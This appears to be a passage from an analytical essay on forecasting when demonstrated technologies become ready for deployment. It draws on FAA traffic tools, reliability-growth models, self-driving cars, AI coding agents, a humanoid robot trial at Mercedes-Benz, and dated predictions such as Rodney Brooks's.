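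An aircraft's communications equipment also mattered. If the aircraft could receive a digital message, changing its route took about a minute. Otherwise a controller had to read out the whole route for the pilot to type in, which could take four or five minutes. The published percentages imply that controllers approved about 60% of requests for aircraft with the digital link and about 25% of the rest. A shadow trial could not have revealed this, because it measures only whether the advice is right, not whether anyone has time to follow it.

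### From the first sites to the whole country

The Final Approach Spacing Tool succeeded in Dallas, but the FAA stopped after installing it at a few terminal facilities. By 2007, however, all 20 centres that control high-altitude traffic over the continental United States were using the Traffic Management Advisor, which NASA had developed in the same programme.

The difference in their jobs probably explains much of this. While an aircraft is still far away, the Advisor schedules when it should reach the edge of the busy airspace around an airport, so controllers have time to correct a poor prediction. The spacing tool gave advice in the last few dozen miles, where aircraft are turning and merging and a late change of runway immediately creates work. It also had to match local routes and the way local controllers used them, so success in Dallas did not guarantee success in Los Angeles.

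Having to tailor tools to each site was still an obstacle a quarter of a century later. Coupe and colleagues report that their North Texas tool relied on a detailed model of each airport's surface, which took significant time and effort to build and maintain. They planned to replace it with a machine-learning model that would be easier to extend to other airports. Forecasters can learn at least as much from how much work it takes to prepare a second site as from the result at the first.

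A system can meet the same difficulty even when its buyer is committed to using it everywhere. En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM) is the main computer system at the FAA's high-altitude centres. It processes radar data and flight plans and displays each aircraft on the controllers' screens. Controllers cannot do without it, so it had to be far more reliable than a tool that gives optional advice.

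The FAA planned to have ERAM running at all 20 centres by the end of 2010. The software had passed tests at the agency's technical centre in New Jersey, but the tests could not reproduce all the traffic, equipment and local procedures of a working centre. When controllers in Salt Lake City began using ERAM with live traffic in 2009, they found serious faults. The system sometimes attached flight data to the wrong aircraft, and it had trouble passing flights from one controller to another. The FAA paused the rollout while engineers fixed the faults, and later added about $330 million to the budget. The last centre switched fully to ERAM in March 2015, more than four years late.

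Even years of live operation did not expose every fault. In April 2014 a U-2 spy plane filed an unusually complicated flight plan through the airspace of the Los Angeles centre. The altitude information was incomplete, so the software checked the route for conflicts at a huge range of altitudes and ran out of memory. The system failed, and the FAA held flights on the ground across the region for about an hour. The plan was lawful and the aircraft was working normally, but the software had not processed a flight of this kind in that form before.

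### The FAA's SMART system

The FAA began using its newest planning tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), around Washington's three main airports on 21 September 2026. Only 50 days later, on 10 November, it announced that it was extending the system to all 22 of its en route centres. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that SMART is part of a 12-year, $875 million contract with the company Air Space Intelligence.

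SMART plans the flow of traffic, while controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The system combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to predict where too many flights will converge. FAA specialists in Washington study the results and send scheduling recommendations to the agency's national command centre in Virginia. The command centre passes them to local facilities, whose managers decide whether to adopt them.

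Some descriptions make SMART sound more powerful than it is. *DC-area airports first to deploy AI tool for airspace management* (Graham, 2026) quotes the FAA's own account, which includes the aim to "identify potential conflicts before they occur". Controllers often use "conflict" to mean two aircraft on course to come too close, so a reader could mistake SMART for a collision-avoidance system. The headline of *Feds Begin Leaving The Skies To AI In DC* (Chemello, 2026) makes the system sound even more powerful.

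The FAA argues that earlier warning of congestion will reduce delays and save fuel. It says SMART helped reroute 180 flights between September and 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. The total is about 30 hours and 14,000 gallons. The system also limits the harm from a bad recommendation, because people at three levels can reject it before it affects a flight.

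The critics mostly object to how the FAA tested and introduced SMART. On 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the agency to suspend the system until they had answers about safety evaluations, training and oversight. They also asked what standards SMART would have to meet in a planned 90-day evaluation before it went nationwide. If the 90 days began with the first use, the FAA expanded the system 40 days before the evaluation was due to end. Ryan notes that the FAA's announcement did not address the questions about testing and training.

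The controllers' union says the FAA did not consult it on the system's design, testing or implementation, according to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026). Leaving controllers out of the design risks missing the practical problems that limited earlier tools. In the Los Angeles simulation, retired controllers saved about a third of the plans by improvising, and in North Texas the workload of controllers on duty limited how many flights benefited. Critics also say the system won't solve air traffic control's bigger problems, according to Rose's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026).

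On 13 November, three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure led to a nationwide halt in departures. The FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor, saying it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. That explanation is plausible, and the timing alone is not evidence against SMART. But on 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote that they had "yet to receive any substantive information" proving that the FAA had validated the system before expanding it. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that they asked what would keep traffic moving if SMART went down, and raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of deployment.

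The early results are too limited to show whether SMART is ready. The 180 flights in the first 50 days work out to fewer than four a day, and those days fell in autumn, after most of the summer thunderstorms that caused large prediction errors in New York. The FAA's reported figures also leave out how many recommendations local managers turned down and how the agency estimated what would have happened without the new routes. NASA published both for its North Texas trial, so outsiders know that the predictions there were good and that few flights used them.

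A sceptic could still have made the opposite mistake about SMART and forecast too late a date. In September, Chemello reported that the FAA expected full implementation at airports across the country by 2028, and the system reached every en route centre within two months. An advisory tool can spread this fast because the FAA can switch it on without first proving that it is safe to rely on. Installing it doesn't guarantee that the centres will use it, as the 12 facilities with New York's departure tool showed.

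## How fast does the gap close, and why does the speed differ?

A system becomes more reliable as engineers find and remove the causes of its failures, a process called reliability growth. Improvement is usually fast at first and then slows, because the faults that cause the most trouble tend to appear soonest.

### The Duane model

The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) traces the mathematics of this process to a 1964 paper by James Duane, an engineer at General Electric. Duane studied test programmes for complex aircraft accessories and plotted the total number of failures against total test time, using logarithmic scales for both. The points lay close to a straight line, which means that the number of failures followed a power law:

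total failures after time *T* = *a* × *T*^(1 − *α*)

The constant *a* reflects how unreliable the system was at the start, and *α* measures how quickly it improves. If *α* is zero, failures keep arriving at the same rate. Dividing *T* by the number of failures gives the average time between failures so far, which is *T*^*α* / *a*. The early failures drag this average down, so the current time between failures is longer:

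current time between failures = *T*^*α* / (*a* × (1 − *α*))

Reliability therefore rises in proportion to total exposure raised to the power *α*. Exposure adds up across all copies of a system, so 100 machines running for one hour count as 100 hours. *Power law (Duane) model*, a page in the engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, gives 0.3 to 0.6 as the typical range for *α* in industry.

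In an example from NIST, a system failed eight times in a 1,500-hour test. The first failure came after 33 hours, but by the end the system ran about 333 hours between failures. The value of *α* was 0.437. To reach 3,330 hours between failures at the same *α*, the test would have to be about 194 times as long, which is 33 years for one machine or four months for 100 machines.

At *α* = 0.4, a tenfold improvement needs 10^(1/0.4), or about 316 times the exposure. A small change in *α* makes a large difference.

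| *α* | Exposure needed to double the time between failures | Exposure needed to increase it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 times | 2,154 times |
| 0.4 | 5.7 times | 316 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.6 | 3.2 times | 46 times |

The model summarises what happened in past test programmes, and a new system may not follow it. It also assumes that engineers keep fixing faults and that the conditions of use stay the same.

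### Why rare faults are slow to find

In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published data that help explain the slowdown. He studied faults in nine widely used IBM software products and estimated how long one machine would run, on average, before each fault caused a problem. The first two columns of the table give the results for one product, and the third is calculated from them.

| Average running time before the fault causes a problem | Share of faults | Share of problems |
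|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34% | 0.7% |
| 500 or 1,600 years | 47% | 5% |
| 50 or 160 years | 15% | 16% |
| 16 years | 2% | 13% |
| 5 years or less | 2% | 66% |

Removing the most troublesome 2% of faults would prevent two-thirds of the problems. A third of the faults are so rare that a laboratory running ten machines for a year would have a 0.2% chance of seeing any given one.

Suppose IBM had removed each of these faults the first time it caused a problem on any machine. After 10 machine-years of use, the product would have been about 3 times as reliable as at the start. It would have been 10 times as reliable after 100 machine-years and 50 times after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in use would have brought a three- to fivefold improvement, compared with 2.5-fold in the Duane model at *α* = 0.4.

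Real progress is slower than this, partly because repairs can introduce new faults. Because of that risk, Adams advised against sending every customer every repair. Once a product had been in use for hundreds of months, most customers were better off waiting until a fault affected them.

### Karpathy's "march of nines"

Engineers often count reliability in nines. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three, so each extra nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, called progress a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. "Every single nine is the same amount of work," he said, and a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine.

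If work means miles of testing, this is far more optimistic than the Duane model. At *α* = 0.4, the second nine needs 316 times the exposure of the first, the third 100,000 times and the fourth about 30 million times. How long each nine takes depends on how fast the developer's exposure grows. If total exposure rises tenfold every year, each nine takes two and a half years. If it only doubles every year, each nine takes more than eight years. Once a fleet stops growing, each nine takes hundreds of times as long as the one before.

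Karpathy recalled that Tesla gained two or three nines in about five years, but he was unsure of the number and did not say which failures he was counting. At *α* = 0.4, even two nines would have required 100,000 times the exposure, and Tesla's mileage grew far less than that. If Karpathy's recollection is right, most of the improvement must have come from something other than fixing faults one by one, such as better neural networks or more training data.

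Waymo's California test cars drove 5,128 miles per disengagement in 2016 and 29,945 in 2020, an improvement of about 55% a year. By this rough measure, adding one nine of reliability, a tenfold improvement, takes a little over five years. Annual gains ranged from 9% to 127%, though some of this variation was probably chance.

Over roughly the same period, the fleet's total mileage grew about fifteenfold, from 1.3 million miles to 20 million. At *α* = 0.4, the Duane model would predict a threefold improvement, but the actual improvement was nearly sixfold, which implies an *α* of about 0.65. The 2020 figure rests on only 21 disengagements, so an *α* of 0.5 would also fit. Waymo also tested its software in simulation, so road miles understate its total testing. Waymo's record is therefore consistent with both Karpathy's rule and the Duane model, but neither predicts it closely.

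### What happens when the operational domain grows

Waymo's progress appeared to reverse in 2021, when it changed vehicles and tested more in San Francisco. By 2025, its figure was still 36% below the 2020 peak.

Widening the domain interrupts the growth in reliability because the car may have to regain some of its reliability in the new conditions. Suppose it fails once every 100,000 miles in the suburbs where it has operated for years, but once every 10,000 miles in a new city. Reaching the suburban failure rate in the city would take 316 times the city driving done so far, if *α* is 0.4 and nothing learned in the suburbs helps.

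Much of what a car learns in one place is useful in another. Waymo took nearly four years to go from its public opening in Phoenix to a fully open service in San Francisco, but only a little over two more to reach a total of 14 cities. A forecaster who assumes every later city will take as long as the first will be too pessimistic.

### How quickly AI agents are improving

The best agent's success rate on the Remote Labor Index, the test based on paid freelance projects, rose sixfold in the nine months to July 2026 and more than doubled again by November. Longer time limits and better software contributed to these gains, but few technologies improve this quickly even with such help.

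The failure rate changed much less, falling from 97.5% in October 2025 to 84.2% in July 2026 and 58.7% in November. Agents would have to cut it to 10% to reach Karpathy's first nine. Success rates can multiply quickly when they start near zero, but a client who wants dependable work cares how many projects still fail.

In programming, the gap may even have widened. METR's study of code reviewed by maintainers found that their acceptance rates improved about ten percentage points a year more slowly than automatic test scores. METR considered this result only suggestive, and with five models and four reviewers it is weak evidence. The study also predates the large gains of 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports that agents' ability to help with AI research is still improving rapidly and is getting harder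 to measure.

The ratios in the same study can be roughly converted into delays. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon was about six times as long when judged by tests as when judged by maintainers, and horizons must double 2.6 times to make up that difference. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, which gives a delay of about a year and a half. The four-month doubling time of more recent models gives less than a year. GPT-5's gap was larger, and the same two doubling times give a delay of one and a half to two and a half years. These estimates assume that the horizon measured by maintainers grows as fast as the one measured by tests, but METR has weak evidence that it doesn't.

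### The three fields compared

There is too little data on air traffic control tools to calculate a rate of improvement. That requires at least two measurements of the same tool, in similar conditions, before and after a period of use. Most published studies test a tool once, and the next study tests a different tool. For example, NASA's North Texas trial carefully measured prediction accuracy and use, but there was no second trial to show whether controllers approved more requests as they got used to the tool.

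| Field | Size of the gap | Delay | Direction of change | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | For Tesla in 2016, no takeovers in the film and one every three miles in reported tests | 5 to 25 years from demonstration to public service | Closing in familiar places, reopening with new vehicles and places | Years of public data on takeovers, which are a poor measure of failure; good crash data for Waymo |
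| AI agents | A factor of about 2 between tests and reviewers for code; up to 7 between benchmarks | Very roughly 1 to 2.5 years for code; unknown for most whole jobs | Success rates rising fast; reviewers' acceptance perhaps rising more slowly than test scores | Many direct comparisons, mostly small and quickly out of date |
| Air traffic control tools | In North Texas, 84% of the predicted saving per flight, but only 7% of the suggested flights rerouted | From 50 days to about a decade between first use and national installation; some tools never spread | Unknown | Careful single trials, with little follow-up |

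The delays should not be ranked against each other, because public taxi service requires a car to work without a driver, while an air traffic tool counts as installed even if controllers seldom use it.

### Why the speeds differ

The delay depends on how many nines a job needs and how quickly a system gains them. How serious a failure would be largely determines how many nines are needed. If clients will accept an agent that does nine jobs in ten properly, a system with one nine is already good enough. A car that crashed on one trip in ten, or even one in 1,000, would be useless as a taxi.

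The harm a mistake can do also varies within a field. Patel raised with Karpathy the common argument that self-driving took so long because its mistakes are so harmful, and human drivers make one only about every 400,000 miles, or seven years. Karpathy replied that mistakes in production software can be just as harmful, since one security flaw might expose millions of people's personal records. An agent also writes code continuously, so it would do seven years of human work in much less time. Karpathy made an exception for "vibe coding", in which people casually have an AI model write a program and barely inspect the result. The same agent can therefore be ready to build a personal web page years before anyone should trust it with a bank's payment system.

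Mistakes are less serious when someone can catch them before they do harm. A programmer can run a change in a separate copy of the program and discard it if it fails. This also makes exposure easier to gain. At *α* = 0.4, a developer who has tested an agent on 1,000 tasks needs 316,000 for a tenfold improvement, which is manageable if a computer can score the results. A car company that has driven a million miles needs 316 million. Agents lose much of this advantage in work such as jewellery design or film editing, where a person has to judge each result.

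Controllers can also reject bad advice, but they have little time to check it. The controllers in the North Texas trial would not have had more time with better predictions, so better software alone could not have closed the gap there.

Users of agents can also choose which tasks to hand over. A company can let an agent write routine tests while its engineers design the database, then give the agent more work as it improves. Waymo has some of this freedom because it decides where its cars operate, but a car on the street has to deal with everything that happens there. The FAA had even less freedom with ERAM, because the system had to process every flight plan that reached a centre, including the U-2's.

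Updates are much faster in software. Karpathy agreed with Patel that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". A developer can replace the model behind every copy of an agent in a day. Google launched four Gemini 4 models in autumn 2026, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Waymo can update its software quickly too, but new sensors require new vehicles, and NASA's North Texas tool needed a detailed model of each airport's surface.

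Regulation slows cars more than agents. A robotaxi company needs permits in California, while nobody needs a licence to use a programming agent. But regulation cannot explain most of the cars' delay. Arizona imposed few requirements, and Waymo still took almost three years to go from its first driverless tests there to public service. The FAA was able to extend SMART in 50 days partly because it both operates and regulates the air traffic system.

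Patel also suggested that agents might improve faster than self-driving cars did, because much of the work on the cars went into basic perception and common sense, which today's large AI models already have. Putting an agent to work in a new profession might therefore be more like taking a working robotaxi to a new city than building one from nothing. Karpathy was not sure how much of this ability the models already provided, and thought it would take about a decade before agents could work like employees. The rise in freelance scores over the following year supports Patel's view. But no agent had met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff by November 2026, so the gaps Karpathy described had not all closed.

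### AI-written code at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The strongest evidence that the gap can close quickly comes from programming at the AI companies themselves. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October for its planned stock market listing, states that its Claude models now write about 90% of the company's code, as LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported. Infobae put the share at over 90% of code contributions in September, with daily code contributed per engineer at more than 45 times the 2024 level. Earlier in the year, PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) had put the share at over 80% and reported an eightfold increase in code per engineer compared with 2021–2024.

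Anthropic released its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Reaching over 90% took about 19 months from then. In early 2025, METR's trial found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI. A forecaster who expected a delay like that of self-driving cars at the time would have been badly wrong.

Anthropic had all the conditions for fast progress. Its engineers could check the code, choose the tasks and stop a bad change before it reached customers, and no regulator had to approve the switch. They were also unusually skilled at using Claude and could ask colleagues to improve it. Without these advantages, other companies may take longer.

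The 90% figure is Claude's share of the code that the company kept, so it leaves out the attempts that engineers rejected. If Claude writes 180 changes, engineers discard half of them, and people write another ten, Claude still wrote 90% of the changes that were kept. The figure also doesn't measure how long people spent giving instructions and checking the results, or how many faults turned up later.

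The 45-fold increase in code does not mean a 45-fold increase in useful work. If Claude wrote 90% of the code and people wrote the rest by hand, each engineer would be writing about 4.5 times as much as they did without Claude in 2024, which is hard to believe. Claude's share may be well above 90%, or the two figures may measure code differently.

In the same month, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This figure measures how often people took part, but it doesn't distinguish an engineer who corrected one line from one who redesigned the whole change. Some of those changes might also have succeeded without help.

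The two companies' figures are compatible. If AI wrote 90 of every 100 changes at a single company and people helped with 88, then AI and people would both have worked on at least 78. The figures suggest that agents are ready to write most of the code at leading AI companies under human direction, but not to do most of the work unsupervised.

Neither figure measures how fast AI research is advancing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), a safety report on one of its models, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, and that people remained involved even as some parts became automated. But in late November, The News International reported that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to develop its successors, a major factor in the lab's progress. Google had released newer models in the meantime,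 so both statements could be accurate, but the October finding may be out of date.

METR found a clearer acceleration at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the increase. A doubling is very large for a research field, but far smaller than the 45-fold rise in code. If writing code had taken half of the researchers' time and agents reduced that to nothing, research would go at most twice as fast, because the other half of the work would remain.

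OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how researchers spend their time, the experiments they run and the capability of the resulting models, as well as code. Complete research projects are a harder test still. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to find a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempts used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time but achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement.

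## How should a forecaster discount a demonstration?

A forecaster can turn a demonstration into a dated probability in six steps:

1. State the readiness claim: the job, the conditions, the failure rate, the human help and a deadline.
2. List what the organisers controlled, such as the task, the site, the number of attempts and the people standing by.
3. Estimate how common the missing situations are, and how often the system would fail in them.
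4. Choose a reference class, which is a group of earlier cases that resemble this one, and find out how long they took and how many never succeeded.
5. Start from the probability that the reference class suggests, and update it with the demonstration.
6. Name the next evidence that would change the forecast.

It helps to do the fourth step before watching the film, because a forecaster who is already impressed can easily pick comparisons that justify the impression.

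### Updating by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule determines how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a forecaster gives a system a 20% chance of being nearly ready, or odds of 0.25. A clean demonstration would succeed 95% of the time if the system were nearly ready and 80% of the time if it were not. After a success, the odds rise to 0.25 × 0.95/0.80, or about 0.30, which is a probability of 23%. All the numbers in this example, including those in the table, are invented.

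| Evidence | Chance if nearly ready | Chance if not | Ratio | Forecast, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean demonstration succeeds | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 23% |
| Clean demonstration fails | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 6% |
| Off-nominal trial succeeds | 70% | 10% | 7 | 64% |
| Off-nominal trial fails | 30% | 90% | 0.33 | 8% |
| Both succeed | 66.5% | 8% | 8.3 | 68% |

Passing the clean demonstration raises the estimated probability that the system is ready by only three percentage points, because an unready system would usually pass too. Passing the off-nominal trial raises it by 44 points, even though a ready system is more likely to fail that trial than the clean demonstration. The size of the increase depends on how differently ready and unready systems perform on the test.

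A failed clean demonstration would be strong evidence against readiness, but the public seldom sees one. If a company can keep filming until an attempt succeeds, it will almost certainly have a success to show, whether or not its system is ready. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the forecast should stay at about 20%.

The last row assumes that the two results are independent for a system of a given readiness, so one success doesn't make the other more likely. Repeated demonstrations seldom meet this condition. If a forecaster treated ten successful runs of the same routine as independent, the probability would rise from 20% to 58%, even though the later runs might add almost no new information.

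Forecasters rarely have good data for the two chances, so they should try several plausible values. The exact values don't matter if the forecast hardly changes, but if it changes a lot, the forecasters know which fact to look for next.

### Reference-class forecasting

The starting probability often matters more than the demonstration. In Israel in the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum on decision-making. Its members estimated that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years, and rated Kahneman's team as slightly below average. The team finished eight years later.

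The expert already knew all this but still made an estimate as optimistic as everyone else's. Forecasters usually build a forecast from the details of the plan, an approach Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the inside view. The outside view starts from what happened to similar projects.

In *Intuitive Prediction* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky proposed a way to combine the two. The forecaster finds the average for the reference class, makes an intuitive estimate, and moves the estimate towards the average:

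corrected estimate = class average + *r* × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here *r* is the correlation between past intuitive estimates and actual results. If such estimates were worthless, *r* would be zero and the forecaster would use the average for similar systems. Suppose similar systems took five years on average to get from demonstration to service, an engineer expects this one to take one year, and *r* is 0.3. The corrected estimate is 5 + 0.3 × (1 − 5), or 3.8 years.

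Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a planning method. In 2002 Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Almost nine in ten cost more than forecast. On average, costs exceeded forecasts by 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Forecasts had not become more accurate in 70 years, so planners had evidently not learned from earlier overruns.

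In 2004, the British government issued guidance based on this work, telling rail planners to add 40% to their cost estimates if they wanted an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% if they wanted an 80% chance. For one planned tram line in Edinburgh, this raised a basic estimate of £255 million to £357 million with the smaller addition and £400 million with the larger. Edinburgh eventually paid £776 million for a line that combined parts of two planned routes, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the overrun was probably much larger than the method allowed for.

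Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) tested reference-class forecasting on data from real projects. It predicted cost and duration better than the usual methods, which simulate a project's schedule or extrapolate from its progress. This is encouraging, but most of those projects were of familiar kinds, with plenty of precedents.

A new technology may have no fair reference class. A humanoid robot in a factory resembles a self-driving car because it moves among people, an industrial robot because it works at a fixed station, and a programming agent because engineers can retrain it in weeks. Self-driving cars took 5 to 25 years to go from demonstration to public service, while Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's code about 19 months after Claude Code launched. A forecaster can therefore justify very different dates by choosing a different class.

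This is a good argument against relying on a single class, but the inside view has the same problem. An engineer who predicts that the remaining faults will take a year to fix is also generalising from earlier ones. It is better to use several classes, state how much weight each gets and accept a wide range of dates.

The set of past projects used for comparison must also include failures. Nissan never delivered its self-driving models and Ford closed its robotaxi venture, so an average delay calculated only from successful projects would leave both out. Forecasters can avoid this by calculating what share of similar projects was in service after two, five and ten years, counting abandoned projects as not in service.

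### A humanoid robot on Mercedes-Benz lines

On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, and the result of a test with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid worked on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line would need them, a job known as kitting. A second Gemini model tracked the workflow.

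A forecaster cannot judge readiness from a 96% success rate alone. A checkable claim would be that by the end of 2028, humanoid robots will do this job for full shifts in at least one Mercedes plant. They would have to keep up with the line, let at most one wrong or missing bracket in 1,000 reach it, and need a person's help at most once an hour. These limits are invented, and Mercedes may need different ones.

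The partners who organised the demonstration chose the task, and that choice makes a large difference to the result. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists the same model's results on other tasks.

| Task | Previous model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a toolbox lid | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
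| Kitting at Mercedes | – | 96% |

If the partners had tested sweeping, the headline figure might have been about half as high. Picking brackets is still a reasonable task to test, because factories need it done, while few would use a humanoid to close toolboxes.

The robot was also prepared with thousands of simulated trials and digital copies of the workplaces (Abel, 2026, *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5*). Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said that a few weeks of additional training had greatly improved performance, and that performance fell only slightly on the real line (宋子乔, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). That drop is one of the most useful facts about the test because it directly measures part of the readiness gap, but Cardenas gave no number for it.

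凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose how long the task lasted, how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line was moving. If the robot succeeded 24 times in 25, its true failure rate could be as high as 18%, at the 95% confidence level used in the rule of three. With the same success rate over 1,000 attempts (960 successes), the limit would be about 5%.

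It is also unclear what counted as a success. Suppose a container holds ten brackets and errors are independent. If 96% is the success rate per bracket, the robot fills about 66% of containers correctly. If 96% is the rate per container, the robot gets about 99.6% of brackets right.

The press reports describe the robot as working autonomously, but they do not say whether anyone supervised it, freed stuck parts or restarted it after an error. They also do not say whether such help counted as a failure, as it did in Figure's test in rented homes.

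A full shift would include situations missing from the demonstration, such as tangled or bent brackets, a bin of the wrong parts, an empty bin and a colleague reaching across. Suppose such events affect 3% of picks and the robot fails on 40% of them. If it fails on 4% of ordinary picks, it fails on about 5.1% of all picks. Most of those failures still happen on ordinary picks, whereas most of a mature robotaxi's failures would probably come from unusual events. If 96% is the success rate for single brackets, the robot has not yet mastered its normal conditions.

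The failure rate would then have to fall 40-fold to meet the limit of one in 1,000. In the Duane model with *α* at 0.4, that takes about 10,000 times as much exposure. But the toolbox result rose from 0% to 93% from one model to the next, so retraining can bring much faster progress than repairing faults one at a time. The factory could also add a camera that checks each container. If it caught 39 errors in 40, one bracket in 1,000 would reach the line wrong.

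Someone would still have to correct those errors. At one pick every 30 seconds, a 4% failure rate means about five errors an hour, which is too many to support the claim unless the robot can correct most of them itself. Abel argues that a human worker makes practically no errors at this job, but gives no source. A measured human error rate would be a much better standard than perfection.

In March 2025, Mercedes was testing Apollo robots on logistics tasks at its Berlin site and planning to use humanoids across its American and European factories, according to Autocar's *Mercedes-Benz begins using AI robotics to make its cars* (2025). Twenty months later the project was still at the proof-of-concept stage. A closer precedent is Figure's work for BMW in South Carolina. The companies announced their agreement in January 2024, and by November 2025 Figure reported that its robots had loaded more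 than 90,000 sheet-metal parts there. That was much faster than one would expect from the history of self-driving cars, but it was a single pilot project and the count was Figure's own.

The weights and chances in the next table are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably choose others.

| Reference class | Weight | Chance of meeting the claim by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | 30% | 5% |
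| Factory robots | 50% | 25% |
| Software agents | 20% | 50% |

Multiplying each weight by its chance and adding the results gives a starting probability of 24%.

A 96% success rate on two working lines is better evidence than a laboratory film. If a robot that will meet the claim is twice as likely to achieve that rate as one that won't, the forecast rises from 24% to 39%.

How much the demonstration should change the forecast depends on facts that Google DeepMind has not disclosed. If the robot made 25 attempts with an engineer helping, the likelihood ratio might be only 1.2, for a forecast of 27%. If it made several thousand attempts without help, the ratio might be 4, for a forecast of 56%. A month's log of errors and interventions, or an order from Mercedes for a fleet of robots, would be more useful than another film. As of late November, only Google's robotics partners could use the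 model, and it had no public price or release date.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, is one of the best-known sceptics of quick deployment. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050, which makes his forecasts easier to check than most.

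Many of the predictions give a "no earlier than" year for an event. The table shortens the wording of five predictions, and its verdicts may differ from Brooks's own.

| Prediction | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities no earlier than 2025 | Waymo was open in 14 cities by September 2026 | Right, and close |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere passengers like, even in part of one major US city, no earlier than 2032 | Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024 | About eight years too pessimistic |
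| Popular press stories by 2020 that the era of deep learning is over | Some appeared, but deep learning went on to produce today's AI models | Right about the press |
| Two US companies launch people into orbit by 2022 | SpaceX did so in 2020, and Boeing in June 2024 | Over a year too optimistic |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available between 2030 and 2040 | – | Still open |

Brooks could defend the San Francisco prediction by pointing out that Waymo's cars get remote help and don't always stop exactly where a passenger asks. That defence is partly right, but needing remote help did not stop Waymo from running a large taxi service. A forecaster who used the 2032 date to plan a taxi business would have expected such a service years too late.

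A "no earlier than" prediction is also hard to prove wrong. It counts as correct every year until the event happens, even if its date is far too late. Someone who predicted in 2018 that no car would carry a paying passenger without a driver before 2100 would have been marked correct in both 2018 and 2019. The prediction about robot hands is better because it also has a latest date, so it can turn out too pessimistic or too optimistic.

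In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks argued that robots can't learn fine manipulation from video alone, because human skill depends heavily on touch. In January 2026 he predicted that the dexterity of robots in service would remain far below that of human hands beyond 2036. The Mercedes test does not refute his prediction, since sorting brackets needs only a small part of what a hand can do. Robots might still take over many factory jobs while their hands remain much clumsier than a person's.

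### The AI Futures Project's shorter forecast

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes AI systems automating AI research during 2027. The group's follow-up, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the scenario's rapid advance from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Not counting any help from AI, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further. By July, newer data had raised the 65% figure to about 75%.

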